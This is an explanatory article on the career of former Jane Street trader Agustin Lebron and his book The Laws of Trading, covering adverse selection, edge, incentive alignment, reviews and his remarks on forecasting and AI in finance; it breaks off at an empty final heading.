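# Agustin Lebron: from Jane Street trader to author of The Laws of Trading

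## What did Agustin Lebron do before, at and after Jane Street?

Agustin Lebron is an electrical engineer who became a trader and researcher at Jane Street, a New York trading firm, where he wrote training material for new recruits. In 2019 he published *The Laws of Trading*, a book on how professional traders make decisions and what other people might learn from them. He has also run a consulting firm, Essilen Research, and a subscription newsletter on trading research.

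### Proprietary trading, market making and Jane Street

Jane Street's main business is proprietary trading, or prop trading, which means it trades with its own money, keeps the profit and bears the loss. A fund manager charges a fee to invest other people's savings, and a broker charges a commission to carry out customers' orders, so both can earn a living even in a year when they judge the market poorly. A prop firm doesn't have that income, so it needs a reason to expect its trades to make money. Traders call that reason an edge, and it is usually a better understanding of something than other traders have.

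Jane Street is also one of the world's largest market makers. A market maker continuously offers to buy a security at one price, the bid, and to sell it at a slightly higher price, the offer. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), by an anonymous reviewer, includes a long quotation of one of Lebron's examples, which involves an imaginary South African mining company. The market maker's model puts the fair value of a share (the trader's best estimate of what it is worth) at 54.35 rand, so the market maker plans to bid 54.25 and offer at 54.45, for 1,000 shares on each side.

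If one customer sells 1,000 shares at the bid and another buys 1,000 at the offer, the market maker earns 0.20 rand a share, or 200 rand before costs, and is left with no shares. The customers have paid a little to trade immediately. But suppose only the seller turns up, and knows of a problem at the mine that means the shares are really worth 53.75. The market maker has then lost 500 rand, the profit on two and a half of those pairs of trades. This is adverse selection, the tendency of a deal to be available mainly when the other side knows something you don't, and a good part of Lebron's book is about it.

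A small group of traders and technologists started Jane Street in 2000, in what the firm's *Who We Are* calls a tiny New York office. Several early employees came from Susquehanna (SIG), a former SIG trader recalls in Moontower's *A Jane Street alum teaches trading*. Jane Street now has more than 3,000 employees and trades on over 200 venues in 45 countries. It also does some work for clients, so the distinction between trading for oneself and trading for others is less clear in practice than in the definition.

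Recent coverage of Jane Street describes events that took place years after Lebron left. eFinancialCareers (2020), in a jobs guide that it has since updated, put the firm's trading revenue for the second and third quarters of 2025 at $16.9 billion and net income at $10.6 billion. It also noted that an Indian regulator had accused the firm of manipulating the market with one of its most profitable strategies. Butcher (2026), in *Jane Street's big white men with sparse LinkedIn profiles*, mentioned a loss of $15 billion in July 2026, though the same site has also given a figure of $12 billion.

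Butcher was writing about who runs Jane Street, which is hard for outsiders to find out. Bloomberg had identified 26 senior people, and Butcher called that a feat because Jane Street's staff seldom advertise their careers on LinkedIn. This reticence may be one reason so little about Lebron's years there is public.

### Engineering and poker

Wiley, the publisher of Lebron's *The Laws of Trading*, says he started out as an electrical engineer and then moved to Jane Street. In a shorter biography on the bookseller Abbey's page for *The Laws of Trading*, he "began his career" at Jane Street, with no mention of engineering. The longer version is more reliable, since the finance podcast The Derivative also introduced him as an engineer who turned prop trader in *Using the Laws of Trading to find our edge with Agustin Lebron*, and spent about the first ten minutes on why engineers are drawn to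 markets. None of the biographies from his publisher or his interviewers gives a degree, a university, an engineering employer or the dates of his time at Jane Street.

Lebron may have worked for the chipmaker Maxim Integrated Products, which owns a US patent filed on 28 November 2006 that lists an Agustin Lebron as the first of three inventors. *Methods and Apparatus for Simultaneous Automatic Gain, Phase and DC Offset Correction* (Lebron, Kouznetsov and Kilani, 2010) addresses a common problem in radio receivers. The receiver splits an incoming signal into two channels and converts each into digital readings. Imperfect components can make one channel stronger than the other, shift a channel's zero point, or put the two slightly out of step.

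The inventors' circuit counts how often each converter gives its highest and lowest possible readings. If these extremes occur more often than the known statistics of the signal predict, the amplifier is set too high and the circuit turns it down. If the high extremes outnumber the low ones, the zero point has drifted upward. To check whether the channels are out of step, the circuit multiplies their readings together and averages the result. For two unrelated signals the average should be zero, and any remainder is proportional to the error. A drifted zero point would distort this measurement, so the circuit repeats it with certain signs reversed and adds the two results, which cancels the distortion.

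The name, field and date all fit the author of *The Laws of Trading*, but nothing confirms that he is the inventor. If he is, he was working on receiver chips not long before he went into finance. The exact gap is unclear because a company can file for a patent well after the work is done.

According to a machine-made summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Agustin Lebron* (2022), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Lebron changed fields because he was interested in poker and wanted a career that combined engineering with risk-taking. Trading struck him as a balance between the two. The summary needs careful handling, because it presents his remark that software development is "fundamentally an exercise in sociology" as a claim about trading. There is some other support for the link with poker, since the options trader Euan Sinclair discussed the connection between poker and trading when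 he interviewed Lebron for Real Vision (2022), a financial video service.

Like a trader, a poker player has to put money on a judgement before knowing whether it is right, against opponents who may know more, and can play well and still lose. Jane Street has made use of this resemblance in its internships. According to *Understanding Jane Street*, from the finance newsletter The Diff, each intern gets 100 poker chips at the end of the internship and spends half a day answering brainteasers and betting according to how confident they are in their answers. An intern who is often wrong but knows when to bet small can do better than a cleverer one who bets heavily on everything.

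### At Jane Street

Lebron's dates at Jane Street have to be inferred. Wiley calls the financial crisis of 2008 "an interesting time to undertake a career in finance", which suggests that he started in or around that year. He had left by 18 June 2019, when Jubin (2019), reviewing the book, described him as formerly of Jane Street and now the head of a consulting firm. If so, he worked there for at most about eleven years.

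Wiley's biography of Lebron describes the crisis as a formative experience that has stayed with him, but gives no details of what he was trading when Lehman Brothers failed that September or whether he made or lost money. A new trader that autumn would have watched prices move in ways that were close to impossible according to many banks' risk models. Those months may have shaped one of the book's later rules, that something can happen even if it never has before, though Lebron's published biographies do not make the connection.

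Lebron has traded equities (shares in companies), commodities and futures (contracts to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed now). He has also traded options, which give their holder the right but not the obligation to trade at a set price, and other derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else). Wiley says he traded these "over the years", so the list covers his whole career and may include work outside Jane Street.

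He was a researcher as well as a trader. A researcher at this kind of firm looks for patterns or relationships that might make money and tests whether they would still be profitable after real trading costs. Wiley, his publisher, credits him with creating and using several successful strategies, and with evaluating or advising on dozens more. It gives no profit figures and describes none of the strategies, so his record as a trader rests on its word. Wiley would probably leave out these details even if its claims are accurate, since, as it says in its blurb, people who have profitable trades keep them to themselves.

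At Jane Street, Lebron developed training materials for new traders and trading interns. The SIG veteran who writes Moontower ranks Jane Street and SIG at the top for trader education, and mentions another Jane Street alumna, Ricki Heicklen, who now runs bootcamps for traders. Lebron's materials are not public. The closest thing to an outside check on them is Moontower's *Notes on The Laws of Trading*, which calls the book's way of thinking "the water I swam in" at SIG. The book therefore seems to reflect teaching common to these firms, but how much of it began as Lebron's course notes is unknown.

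Lebron says that when hiring, he looked for people who had mastered something, however obscure, and gave less weight to trading experience. The episode page for his interview with Patel, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Agustin Lebron*, lists segments on why expertise in trading is unimportant and why firms should invest in training their people.

Adverse selection connects the two positions. The best people in any field usually have jobs already, so an employer who advertises for experienced traders will hear disproportionately from people other firms were willing to lose. An applicant who has never traded hasn't been through that selection. If the firm can teach trading well, it loses little by hiring someone who has proven their ability in another subject. The argument is weaker for a small firm that has no training programme and needs someone productive next month.

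Jane Street recruits along similar lines. On *3b1b Talent*, a jobs page from the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown, the firm tells readers who have never considered finance that many of its staff were once in the same position. An engineer who liked poker would have been a fairly typical candidate. This similarity makes it hard to tell how far the hiring criteria were Lebron's own and how far they were the firm's.

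### Headlands Technologies

Matthew Andresen and two other alumni of Citadel, a large hedge fund and trading group, founded the quantitative trading firm Headlands Technologies. There is no support for the idea that Lebron helped them. None of his published biographies mentions Headlands or names any other trading firm as his. The Derivative's episode spends about twenty minutes on a hypothetical prop firm that trades cryptocurrency, to try out the book's rules.

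### Essilen Research and later work

Lebron co-founded a consultancy called Essilen Research, according to Real Vision and The Derivative. Wiley and Patel say he runs it. No source names the other founder or gives a founding date. Jubin's review shows only that he was heading a consulting firm by mid-2019.

Wiley describes Essilen's purpose as applying insights from finance more broadly, and Lebron's expertise as teaching people and organisations to think rationally under competition and uncertainty. The Derivative describes him more concretely as helping growing technology companies make better decisions. His remark to Patel about software and sociology gives some idea of what that might involve. He was talking about organising teams and creating processes and culture, which are management problems more than mathematical ones. None of these accounts names a client or describes a case that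 would show whether his advice worked.

In one interview he also mentioned a recruiting business. His published profiles leave it out, so its name, size and relation to Essilen are unclear. It would have suited his interests, since part of the conversation on The Derivative was about how small technology companies can spot and hire very good people.

Lebron was still trading in 2022. His interview with Sinclair on 21 February covered how he was trading cryptocurrencies at the time, and his conversation with Patel that June included several minutes on what market makers do in crypto. Neither Real Vision nor Patel's podcast covers how much he was trading or whether he was using only his own money.

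Real Vision also says he put "decades" of trading experience into his book, which is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. From 2008 to the book's publication in 2019 is eleven years. The library catalogue entry for Lebron's *The laws of trading* (2019) gives his year of birth as 1976, so two decades of trading would have had to begin by the time he was 23, before Jane Street existed and with no time for a career in engineering. The evidence probably supports only "more than a decade".

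The latest description of Lebron is his own, in the undated *What's this Reducible Errors thing*. He tells readers of his newsletter that he is a former Jane Street trader and researcher, the author of "a semi-obscure but well-reviewed book" and a minor personality on financial Twitter. He does not mention Essilen. For $10 a month, subscribers get a weekly video, shot over his shoulder, of him researching trading ideas and building strategies, with the mistakes and dead ends left in. He adds written commentary on what he thought was good and what he would do differently. He writes that his subscribers include students, prop traders, amateurs and more than a few hedge fund managers.

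The format is more like sitting beside a trader at work, which is how much of the industry's training happens, than like reading a finished textbook. It is uncertain whether it is still his main occupation, as no dated source gives him a position in 2025 or 2026, at Essilen or anywhere else.

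## What does The Laws of Trading teach, and how was it received?

Wiley published Lebron's *The Laws of Trading: A Trader's Guide to Better Decision-Making for Everyone* in 2019, with a foreword by the risk manager and author Aaron Brown. According to the publisher's listing, the book is for everyone because every decision is a trade, in which you give up money, time or some other opportunity for something you expect to be worth more. Professional traders make such decisions all day against skilled opponents, and they soon find out what their mistakes cost. The book's premise is that habits of thought that work in those conditions should help other people too.

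According to a reader's review, Brown writes in the foreword that the laws in Lebron's book are laws of the jungle, unlike Newton's laws. He says they hold because "everything contrary to them no longer exists". A trader can break them, but is unlikely to stay in business.

Each of the eleven chapters has one law:

| Chapter | The law in brief |
|---|---|
| 1. Motivation | Know why you are making a trade before you make it |
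| 2. Adverse selection | You are never happy with the amount you traded |
| 3. Risk | Take only the risks that pay you, and hedge (offset) the others |
| 4. Liquidity | Take a risk through whatever is easiest to buy and sell |
| 5. Edge | If you can't explain your edge in five minutes, it isn't very good |
| 6. Models | A model expresses an edge |
| 7. Costs and capacity | If your costs look negligible beside your edge, you have misjudged at least one of them |
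| 8. Possibility | Something can happen even if it never has before |
| 9. Alignment | Aligning everyone's interests is worth the time |
| 10. Technology | If you don't master technology and data, you are losing to someone who does |
| 11. Adaptation | If you aren't getting better, you are getting worse |

Many of the chapters begin with a problem in the markets and end with an everyday one. According to the book's library catalogue entry, the liquidity chapter compares six ways to bet on a single American bank, then moves on to gym memberships, houses and cars. Lebron does the same in interviews. In Product Mastery Now's *Better decision-making for product managers using the 11 Laws of Trading*, he explained the law of risk with the example of a company designing a phone case. The company makes its money by judging what customers want, so it has to risk being wrong about that, but it has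 no special knowledge of exchange rates, so it should negotiate in dollars to avoid currency risk.

### Adverse selection

In the passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Lebron explains this law with the example of a South African mining company, Veldt Resources. You are the market maker, and you estimate the fair value of a share at 54.35 rand. You are about to bid 54.25 and offer at 54.45, for 1,000 shares, when you notice that a rival, Jo, is already bidding 53.50 and offering at 54.00, for 2,000 shares.

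The middle of Jo's market is 53.75, so she presumably thinks the shares are worth 0.60 less than you do. Her offer is also below your bid, so if you switch on your machine, you will immediately buy 1,000 shares from her. You have to decide whether you still want to.

Lebron's answer is to treat Jo's prices as evidence and move your estimate towards hers. How far you move depends on how confident she seems, which he judges by the gap between her bid and her offer. A market maker who is unsure what a share is worth will usually leave a wide gap as protection. Jo's gap is 0.50 and yours is 0.20, so he assumes she is 40% as confident as you are (0.20 / 0.50). If your estimate gets a weight of 100 and hers gets 40, the new fair value is:

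(100 × 54.35 + 40 × 53.75) / 140 = 54.18

At that value, buying 1,000 shares at 54.00 has an expected profit of about 180 rand before costs.

Lebron describes this as a quick, simplified form of Bayesian updating, the standard method for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. A more formal version gives a slightly different number. Suppose the width of each market is proportional to the standard deviation of that trader's error, and the two errors are independent. Each estimate should then get a weight of one divided by its width squared, which is 25 for you and 4 for Jo:

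(25 × 54.35 + 4 × 53.75) / 29 = 54.27

Buying at 54.00 still makes sense, because that price would be too high only if Jo's estimate got more than 58% of the total weight. The choice of formula therefore matters little here. Whether width measures confidence matters more, since Jo might be quoting a wide market only because she had no competition that morning. Lebron makes the comparison only with "all other things equal".

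You buy 1,000 of the 2,000 shares Jo is offering at 54.00. She cancels her market, thinks for a couple of minutes and comes back. If she now bids 53.50 and offers 10,000 shares at 54.05, she knows that somebody disagrees with her, yet she is trying to sell five times as many shares at almost the same price. Unless she is incompetent, your trade was probably bad, and you wish you had bought nothing. If she instead bids 54.00 and offers at 54.50, for 1,000 shares, she has taken your trade seriously and raised her estimate by half a rand. Your trade was probably good, and you wish you had bought all 2,000.

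Almost any uncertain decision can look wrong in hindsight, so regret alone would be a weak basis for a law. It matters more that you can buy far more shares when the trade is bad than when it is good. Jo will sell you 10,000 more when she is sure you are wrong, but she offers only 1,000, at a price above your own estimate, when she thinks you may be right.

Ricki Heicklen, the former Jane Street trader who runs bootcamps, considers this the most important thing to know about trading. In interview excerpts that Moontower published, she advises traders to calculate an order's profit using only the cases in which someone accepts it, because those cases are worse than average and an order that nobody accepts earns nothing.

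Lebron applies the same reasoning to initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company sells shares to the public for the first time. If investors expect the price to jump, they ask for more shares than are available, and each gets only a fraction of their order. When few others want the shares, you get your full order. Suppose you apply for 1,000 shares in each of two offerings, both at $10. The first rises to $12, but you receive only 100 shares and make $200. The second falls to $9, and you receive all 1,000 shares and lose $1,000. You lose $800 overall, even though the two offerings rose by an average of 5%.

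Powerful institutions can create a similar problem by changing the rules after the fact. For example, an exchange may cancel trades at prices it considers erroneous. A trader who bought far too cheaply then loses the profit, while ordinary bad trades stand.

Employers face the same problem as the IPO investor, since the best candidates often have jobs already. Suppose strong and weak engineers are equally common. If a strong engineer sends out two applications before finding work and a weak one sends out 20, only one application in 11 comes from a strong engineer. An employer also learns more slowly than a market maker. You can see from Jo's new prices within minutes what she thought of your trade, but a company may need a year to judge the person it hired, and it seldom finds out how the people it rejected would have done.

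### Edge

In the same chapter, Lebron discusses the paradox of why anyone trades if the trades they can get are worse than they look. Heicklen answers that you need an explanation for why a trade is still worth doing even though it is available to you, for example, that you may be the first person with a chance to do it. Lebron asks for something similar in his chapter on edge.

Lebron's basic claim, which Jubin quotes in her review, is that a trade makes money because you understand and can act on some fact that the "marginal" trader either doesn't understand or can't act on. For a buyer, the marginal trader is the most eager seller who hasn't yet accepted a buyer's bid, who in the Veldt example is Jo. You don't have to be the best trader in the world to profit from her offer, but you do have to know something she doesn't. He warns that she is probably good at her job, because in a mature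 market the bad traders have mostly left or trade very small amounts.

Being able to carry out a trade can matter as much as understanding it. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer gives the example of Sam Bankman-Fried, who made money from the difference between bitcoin prices in Japan and the United States before he founded FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange. The trade needed no sophisticated model, and the hard part was opening a Japanese bank account, moving money between the countries and queueing for hours at banks. Lebron describes similar trades, where many people may have had the idea but only the persistent ones got past the last obstacle.

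That trade also passes the five-minute test. In Lebron's stronger version of the law, an edge's long-term profitability is inversely proportional to the time it takes to explain. This makes more sense as a warning about complexity than as an exact formula, since each condition added to an explanation is one more that could be false.

Lebron wants a story mainly because data can mislead. As one reader of the book noted, some random noise will always make a strategy look profitable. If a researcher tests 1,000 worthless strategies on past prices, using a test that wrongly passes one in 20, about 50 will appear to work. Explaining who is on the other side, and why they are willing to lose money, gives the researcher a second way to check a strategy and suggests when it should stop working. This check is much weaker if the researcher finds the pattern first and invents the story afterwards. The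 chapter includes a section on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what you already believe.

Other people can copy a simple edge, and an employee who leaves can explain it to a competitor in five minutes. Lebron accepts that edges don't last. Advisorpedia's *11 Laws of Trading to Win on Wall Street and Main Street*, an enthusiastic notice based on an advance copy, lists among the book's lessons that the profit on every trade eventually falls to zero. Lebron told Product Mastery Now that companies are too easily persuaded that nobody else could carry out their idea.

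In their Real Vision interview, Euan Sinclair challenged Lebron's belief that "edge is a story." The full conversation is available only to subscribers, and the public description doesn't include Sinclair's argument or Lebron's answer.

The Astral Codex Ten reviewer objects that Lebron dismisses "black box" strategies without much discussion of their merits. The reviewer suspects that opaque models can make money without a story, for two reasons. Recent progress in AI suggests that a system can perform well without a clear mental picture of what it is doing. The reviewer also guesses, while admitting to not knowing, that some models at Renaissance Technologies, a secretive and very successful trading firm, have no story behind them. Lebron anticipated the question in a section of the chapter called "Are Stories Really Necessary?", but he is not known to have replied to the review.

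Whether opaque models contradict Lebron's law depends on what the story has to explain. A firm may be unable to explain why its model bought a particular share on a particular morning, but still know why it makes money overall, for example because it has cleaner data than its competitors and pays less to trade. If that kind of story is enough, opaque models don't contradict the law, but the law rules out much less, because a firm that is fooling itself can say the same about its data. If Lebron means that each pattern needs its own explanation, one profitable model that nobody can explain would be a counterexample.

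Trend following is a difficult case for him for a different reason. A trend follower buys what has been rising and sells what has been falling. That is easy to explain, but it is much harder to say what the trend follower understands that the marginal trader doesn't, since everyone can see the same prices. Lebron and the host of The Derivative spent about four minutes discussing whether trend following has any edge. On this question, the episode notes include only the remark that it "seems to break the law".

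### Alignment

The alignment chapter is about getting people who work together to want the same result. It opens with Victor Niederhoffer, whose hedge fund collapsed in 1997, and much of it concerns fund managers.

A traditional hedge fund charges 2% of the assets it manages each year and 20% of any profit. The 2% encourages managers to raise as much money as possible, whether or not they can invest it well. The 20% encourages them to take risks, because they share in gains but not losses. If a $1 billion fund makes a bet with an equal chance of gaining or losing 10%, its clients gain nothing on average, even before fees. The manager collects $20 million if the bet wins and pays nothing if it loses, so the bet is worth $10 million to the manager on average. If the bet could gain or lose 30% instead, the clients' average gain would still be zero, but the manager's would rise to $30 million.

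Many funds have a high-water mark to limit this. If the $1 billion fund loses 30%, it has $700 million left, and the manager earns no share of profits until it is back at $1 billion. That takes a gain of about 43%, and the manager misses out on $60 million in performance fees on that gain. But a manager can avoid the wait by closing the fund, returning the $700 million and opening a new fund with a fresh mark. How well this works depends on whether investors are willing to come back.

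Lebron's remedy is shared ownership, with decision-makers putting their own capital at stake. Lebron would have fund managers invest most of their own money alongside their clients'. The performance fee would still reward risk, but a manager who gambled and lost would also lose personal savings. A proprietary trading firm goes further, since it has no outside clients to charge. The reviewer wonders how much this explains the success of Renaissance's Medallion fund, which the firm runs mainly for its own staff. Medallion also limits its size, which allows strategies that wouldn't work with more money, so its record can't show whether ownership or size matters more.

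He made a similar argument about other organisations to Product Mastery Now, saying that departments such as marketing and engineering usually have their own incentives, which can produce a dysfunctional company even if everyone means well. He said much of his work with companies is about fixing this. In the book he also argues that a consistent culture is more important than any particular culture. The reviewer agrees, and complains about technology companies that call themselves a family and then lay people off when they have trouble raising money.

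The reviewer is less convinced about shared ownership because Lebron doesn't deal with free riders, people who benefit from others' work without doing their share. The reviewer, for example, owns part of a technology company but was writing the review instead of working. In a company with 1,000 equal owners, someone whose extra effort earns the firm $10,000 receives only $10 of it. Ownership is a much stronger incentive in a partnership of five.

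The reviewer thinks incentives are easier to align when an employer can measure each person's results, as with a salesperson on commission or a portfolio manager. But individual bonuses can create the same problem as fund fees, because a trader who keeps part of each year's profit and never repays a loss has a reason to gamble with the firm's money. Combining a bonus for individual results with a stake that loses value when the firm does badly looks more promising than either alone.

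### Reviews

Reviewers liked the book, though several doubted it was for everyone. Jubin, writing in June 2019, found it "refreshingly cerebral" and thought it essential for traders who want to flourish. But she expected readers who knew nothing about finance to get lost in the options models, and traders to have little interest in applying the lessons elsewhere. She blamed this on the marketing rather than the book. The reader who described Brown's foreword also recommended some prior interest in finance, and suggested Julia Galef's *The Scout Mindset* as a better general book on decisions.

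The Astral Codex Ten review appeared four years later as a finalist in the blog's annual book review contest. The reviewer had never seen a better description of how financial markets work, and singled out the Veldt passage. The reviewer mostly criticized the parts meant for ordinary life. The chapter on motivation, in the reviewer's view, had little that would be new to the blog's readers. The advice to stay liquid seemed wrong to the reviewer for marriage or long scientific projects, which can succeed because people give up the option to leave.

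The reviewer also wanted more about losses from which there is no recovery. A trader who loses everything can often find another job, but some losses outside finance are permanent, so a bet that is favorable on average may still be a mistake. Someone who stakes everything on each of 100 bets, with a 99% chance of winning each one, has only about a 37% chance of winning them all.

Reviewers also differed over Lebron's digressions. The *Scout Mindset* reader found that they made the chapters hard to navigate, but enjoyed several, especially one on how Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, organised its scientists and engineers. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer counted them among the best parts of the book.

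In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, some readers disagreed with the review, and a few objected to trading itself. Several defended the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect the available information. The reviewer had called this theory a lie. The commenters pointed out that traders who find mispriced shares also correct the prices, so a market can be close to efficient because some people profit from its errors. Their point is similar to Lebron's warning about how good the marginal trader is.

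Others called trading a waste of talent. Lebron argues in the book that trading benefits society, partly because markets move capital from rich countries to poorer ones, which raises living standards there. One commenter agreed that it helps to know a price is about $10 rather than $5 or $20, but saw much less value in knowing it is exactly $9.81. That is a reasonable objection to some high-speed trading, though it applies less to market makers in rarely traded shares like Veldt, where two competent people can disagree about the price by more than 1%.

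The book still has readers. Ellison (2025), in *Book rec from Steve Ellison*, recommended it on Daily Speculations, a website that Niederhoffer co-founded.

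## How did Lebron come to speak about forecasting and AI, and what has he said?

Lebron has discussed forecasting mostly in *The Laws of Trading* and in interviews about the book. He has said much less about AI. He argued in the book that people and computers trade better together than either does alone, and in 2022 he talked with Dwarkesh Patel about how AI might change finance.

### From the book to the interviews

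On 1 June 2019, Lebron gave a 35-minute interview on Better System Trader, a podcast for traders. He talked about why traders need stories, how they mistake a model for the thing it describes, and what to do when a model starts to break down. Product Mastery Now also interviewed him that year, for an audience of product managers, about technology, data and risk.

Three more interviews came out in 2022. Euan Sinclair filmed an 80-minute conversation with him in San Diego on 21 February. Real Vision made it available to subscribers on 26 April as *Accelerating the learning process for new traders* (2022). Patel's interview followed on 23 June and probably had the broadest audience, since Patel's other guests have included the science writer Charles C. Mann and the former British government adviser Dominic Cummings.

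The Derivative, a podcast for investors in commodities, managed futures and other alternatives to shares and bonds, probably released its episode that August. The blog of RCM Alternatives, the firm behind the podcast, lists the episode a few entries after a review of July's markets.

Of the five interviews, only Patel's has a published description that mentions AI. None of its timestamps is for AI, so the topic may have come up under another heading, such as the five minutes on why trading is labour-intensive. The Derivative covered automation, but only as part of its discussion of an imaginary cryptocurrency firm.

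### Two kinds of model

In the book, Lebron distinguishes two ways of building a forecast. One is to use a generative model, which is, in a phrase that Jubin quotes, "descriptive of a true underlying structure of the world". The forecaster starts with an account of how something works and fits data to it. The other is to use a phenomenological model, where the forecaster starts with the data and looks for regularities, without explaining what causes them.

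Suppose Veldt, the imaginary mining company, produces gold for $1,500 an ounce and sells it for $2,000. A 1% rise in the gold price adds $20 to the $500 profit on each ounce, which is a 4% increase. If the shares move in line with profits, someone who studies only past prices will find that the shares rise by about 4% whenever gold rises by 1%, and someone who builds a generative model from the company's costs and sales will predict the same.

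If higher wages push the cost up to $1,800, the extra $20 becomes 10% of a $200 profit, so the generative model predicts a 10% rise. The phenomenological model still predicts 4%, and will be wrong until enough new data comes in. The danger Lebron sees in such models is that it is very hard to know when the regularity will stop.

The danger of a generative model is that you mistake it for reality. If Veldt has already agreed to sell next year's gold at a fixed price, a rise in the market price won't increase next year's profits. A trader who doesn't know about the contract will still expect the shares to jump, while someone watching recent prices might notice that the shares no longer follow gold.

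Lebron thinks generative models are best for understanding other people, because you have to imagine what they think and feel. The market maker who tries to work out why Jo changed her prices is building such a model. Astral Codex Ten reports that Lebron considers this a kind of empathy that is good in itself as well as useful.

The reviewer adds that models of markets are unusually easy to check, since prices are explicit and feedback is quick. A trader may lose money this week because of a bad model of Veldt, while it may take a government decades to find out that its model of economic development is wrong. For slower decisions, Lebron recommends writing down your reasons at the time, so that you can't quietly change them once you know the result.

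### Acting on a prediction

Lebron calls a good prediction "useless" unless you also know how to take advantage of it. Suppose the market in Veldt shares is 54.25 bid and 54.45 offered, and you correctly predict that both prices will rise by 0.3% tomorrow. If you buy at 54.45 today and sell at tomorrow's bid of 54.41, you lose 0.04 rand a share. A market maker with the same forecast could profit by raising both prices today, because a market maker earns the gap between bid and offer instead of paying it.

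Trading on a price forecast changes the price, whereas a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. A large buy order pushes the price up, so the last shares cost more than the first. Adverse selection can also turn a good forecast into a loss, because competitors take more of the trades when your model is right than when it is wrong.

Suppose a model is right six times out of ten, and each trade gains or loses 1 rand a share. If you buy 1,000 shares each time, you make 2,000 rand over ten trades. But if you can get only 500 shares when the model is right, and all 1,000 when it is wrong, you lose 1,000 rand. To break even, you need to get about two-thirds of the shares you want on the winning trades. A test on past prices won't show this if it assumes every order goes through.

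Lebron distrusts induction, the assumption that past regularities will continue, for a similar reason. Markets are partly random, and they respond to what people believe about them. According to Jubin, this leads to a corollary to Lebron's law that something can happen even if it never has before: if enough people rely on something being true, it becomes false. For example, if everyone knows that a share rises every January, they will buy it in December, leaving little to gain in January.

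The idea is familiar at Lebron's old firm, Jane Street. An episode of its podcast, Signals and Threads, has a segment on an "anti-inductive market", where patterns tend to disappear once people notice them.

Popular patterns don't always disappear right away, though. Rising prices can attract more buyers, who push prices up further before the trend reverses. Lebron accepts that betting on a trend and betting against it can each make sense at different times. His corollary is therefore a good reason to doubt a popular pattern, but not a way to predict when it will end.

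The danger is greatest when many firms make the same trade. Lebron's example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that failed in 1998. Other firms had copied the fund's trades, so when it had to sell, many of the natural buyers already owned the same things and were in trouble themselves. Past prices were a poor guide to how those trades would behave once so many firms held them. Accounts of the failure often focus instead on the fund's bets on Russia, which defaulted on its debt that year.

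AI could make this kind of herding worse. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a commentary from the University of Texas's McCombs School of Business, cites research by the finance professor Alejandro Lopez-Lira. He told European regulators in June 2025 that trading strategies run by large language models could put the wider financial system at risk. If many firms use the same few models, their systems may interpret news in the same way and all sell at once. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's *Policy Session Four* (2026) also discussed the implications of language models for herding. Better forecasts wouldn't remove this risk, because it comes from how similar the traders are.

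### Two engines

Astral Codex Ten's account of the chapter on possibility uses the example of a two-engine aeroplane that can land safely with one engine. Each engine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given flight. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in a million.

But suppose the failures have a correlation of 0.1, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that the engines always fail together. If each engine fails with probability p and the correlation is ρ, the chance that both fail is:

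p² + ρp(1 − p) = 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.0001009

That is about 1 in 10,000, roughly 100 times more often than if the failures were independent. Each engine is as reliable as before, but the second is a much worse backup.

The reason is easier to see if you imagine that one engine has already failed. If the failures are independent, the other still has only a 0.1% chance of failing. With a correlation of 0.1, which might come from contaminated fuel in both engines, its chance is about 10%. The effect is larger for rarer failures. If each engine failed once in 100 flights, the same correlation would make a double failure only about 11 times more likely.

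Past data may not reveal the correlation. Even with it, there is a 90% chance of completing 1,000 flights without a double failure. If the engines fail independently, the chance is 99.9%, so a clean record does little to show which kind of aeroplane you have. Knowing that both engines use the same fuel would help more, and a generative model includes that kind of knowledge.

The reviewer compares this with the mortgage-backed securities that helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. These securities gave investors a share of the payments on many home loans. Spreading money over thousands of borrowers protects investors well if borrowers default for separate reasons, such as illness or divorce, but much less if house prices fall across the country and many default together.

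### People and computers

One of Lebron's laws is about mastering technology. In 2019 he thought people and computers did the best work together, and he didn't conclude that computers would replace traders. He thought people were better at understanding context and thinking about the larger problem, while computers could carry out a model quickly and repeatedly.

He gave product managers similar advice. He told Product Mastery Now that the use of data had been the biggest story in product development for five years and would be for another five. But he said many companies collected whatever data they could and had no process for using it. Some had gone from respecting a leader's decisions to doing whatever the data suggested. He thought they needed both data and a human brain to analyse it.

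He also wanted firms to consider technical debt, the future work that programmers create when they take shortcuts, and he tries to measure it in the technology chapter. A trading firm that rushes out a new system may make money sooner but then have to spend months repairing it when the market changes.

His claim about people and computers could mean two things. He might have meant that a person should watch the computer's trades and overrule it when something unusual happens, or that people should design and improve the system but let it trade by itself. If a computer trades better without anyone overruling it, that counts against the first reading, but people might still be needed to build the next version.

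### The 2022 interview

Patel's description of his Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Lebron mentions a discussion of how AI will change finance, but gives none of Lebron's answers. According to a machine-made summary of the interview, the effect of AI on markets was uncertain, partly because of problems with "sample efficiency and semantic understanding". The summary also says that AI was unlikely to replace human traders completely. This would be consistent with the book, but the summary garbled Lebron's remark about software and sociology, so it is better evidence of what they discussed than of his exact position.

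Sample efficiency is how much a system can learn from a limited number of examples. It matters in trading because luck can hide a strategy's real quality for years. Suppose a strategy makes an average of $10 million a year, but its results typically vary by $10 million from year to year. If the years are independent, the uncertainty about its average after n years is $10 million divided by the square root of n. After four years, the average is twice this uncertainty, a common standard for ruling out luck. A strategy that makes $5 million a year with the same variation takes 16 years to meet that standard, and the market may have changed by then.

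The problem is smaller for strategies that make thousands of trades a day, because they produce evidence much faster. It also hasn't kept firms from using complex models. In Young Cho, who helps lead Jane Street's machine learning research, discussed on Signals and Threads how hard it is to work with little data, a lot of noise and frequent market changes. The same episode covers the move from simple linear models to deep neural networks, which can represent much more complicated relationships.

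Semantic understanding is the ability to grasp what something means. Suppose Veldt announces it has closed a mineshaft for routine maintenance. A trader who remembers that it did the same maintenance two months ago may suspect a more serious problem. In June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, it was reasonable to expect computers to struggle with this. Today's language models can make the same inference if they have both announcements. If Lebron's case for human traders depended mainly on their understanding of context, it has weakened since he made it.

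### AI in trading in 2025 and 2026

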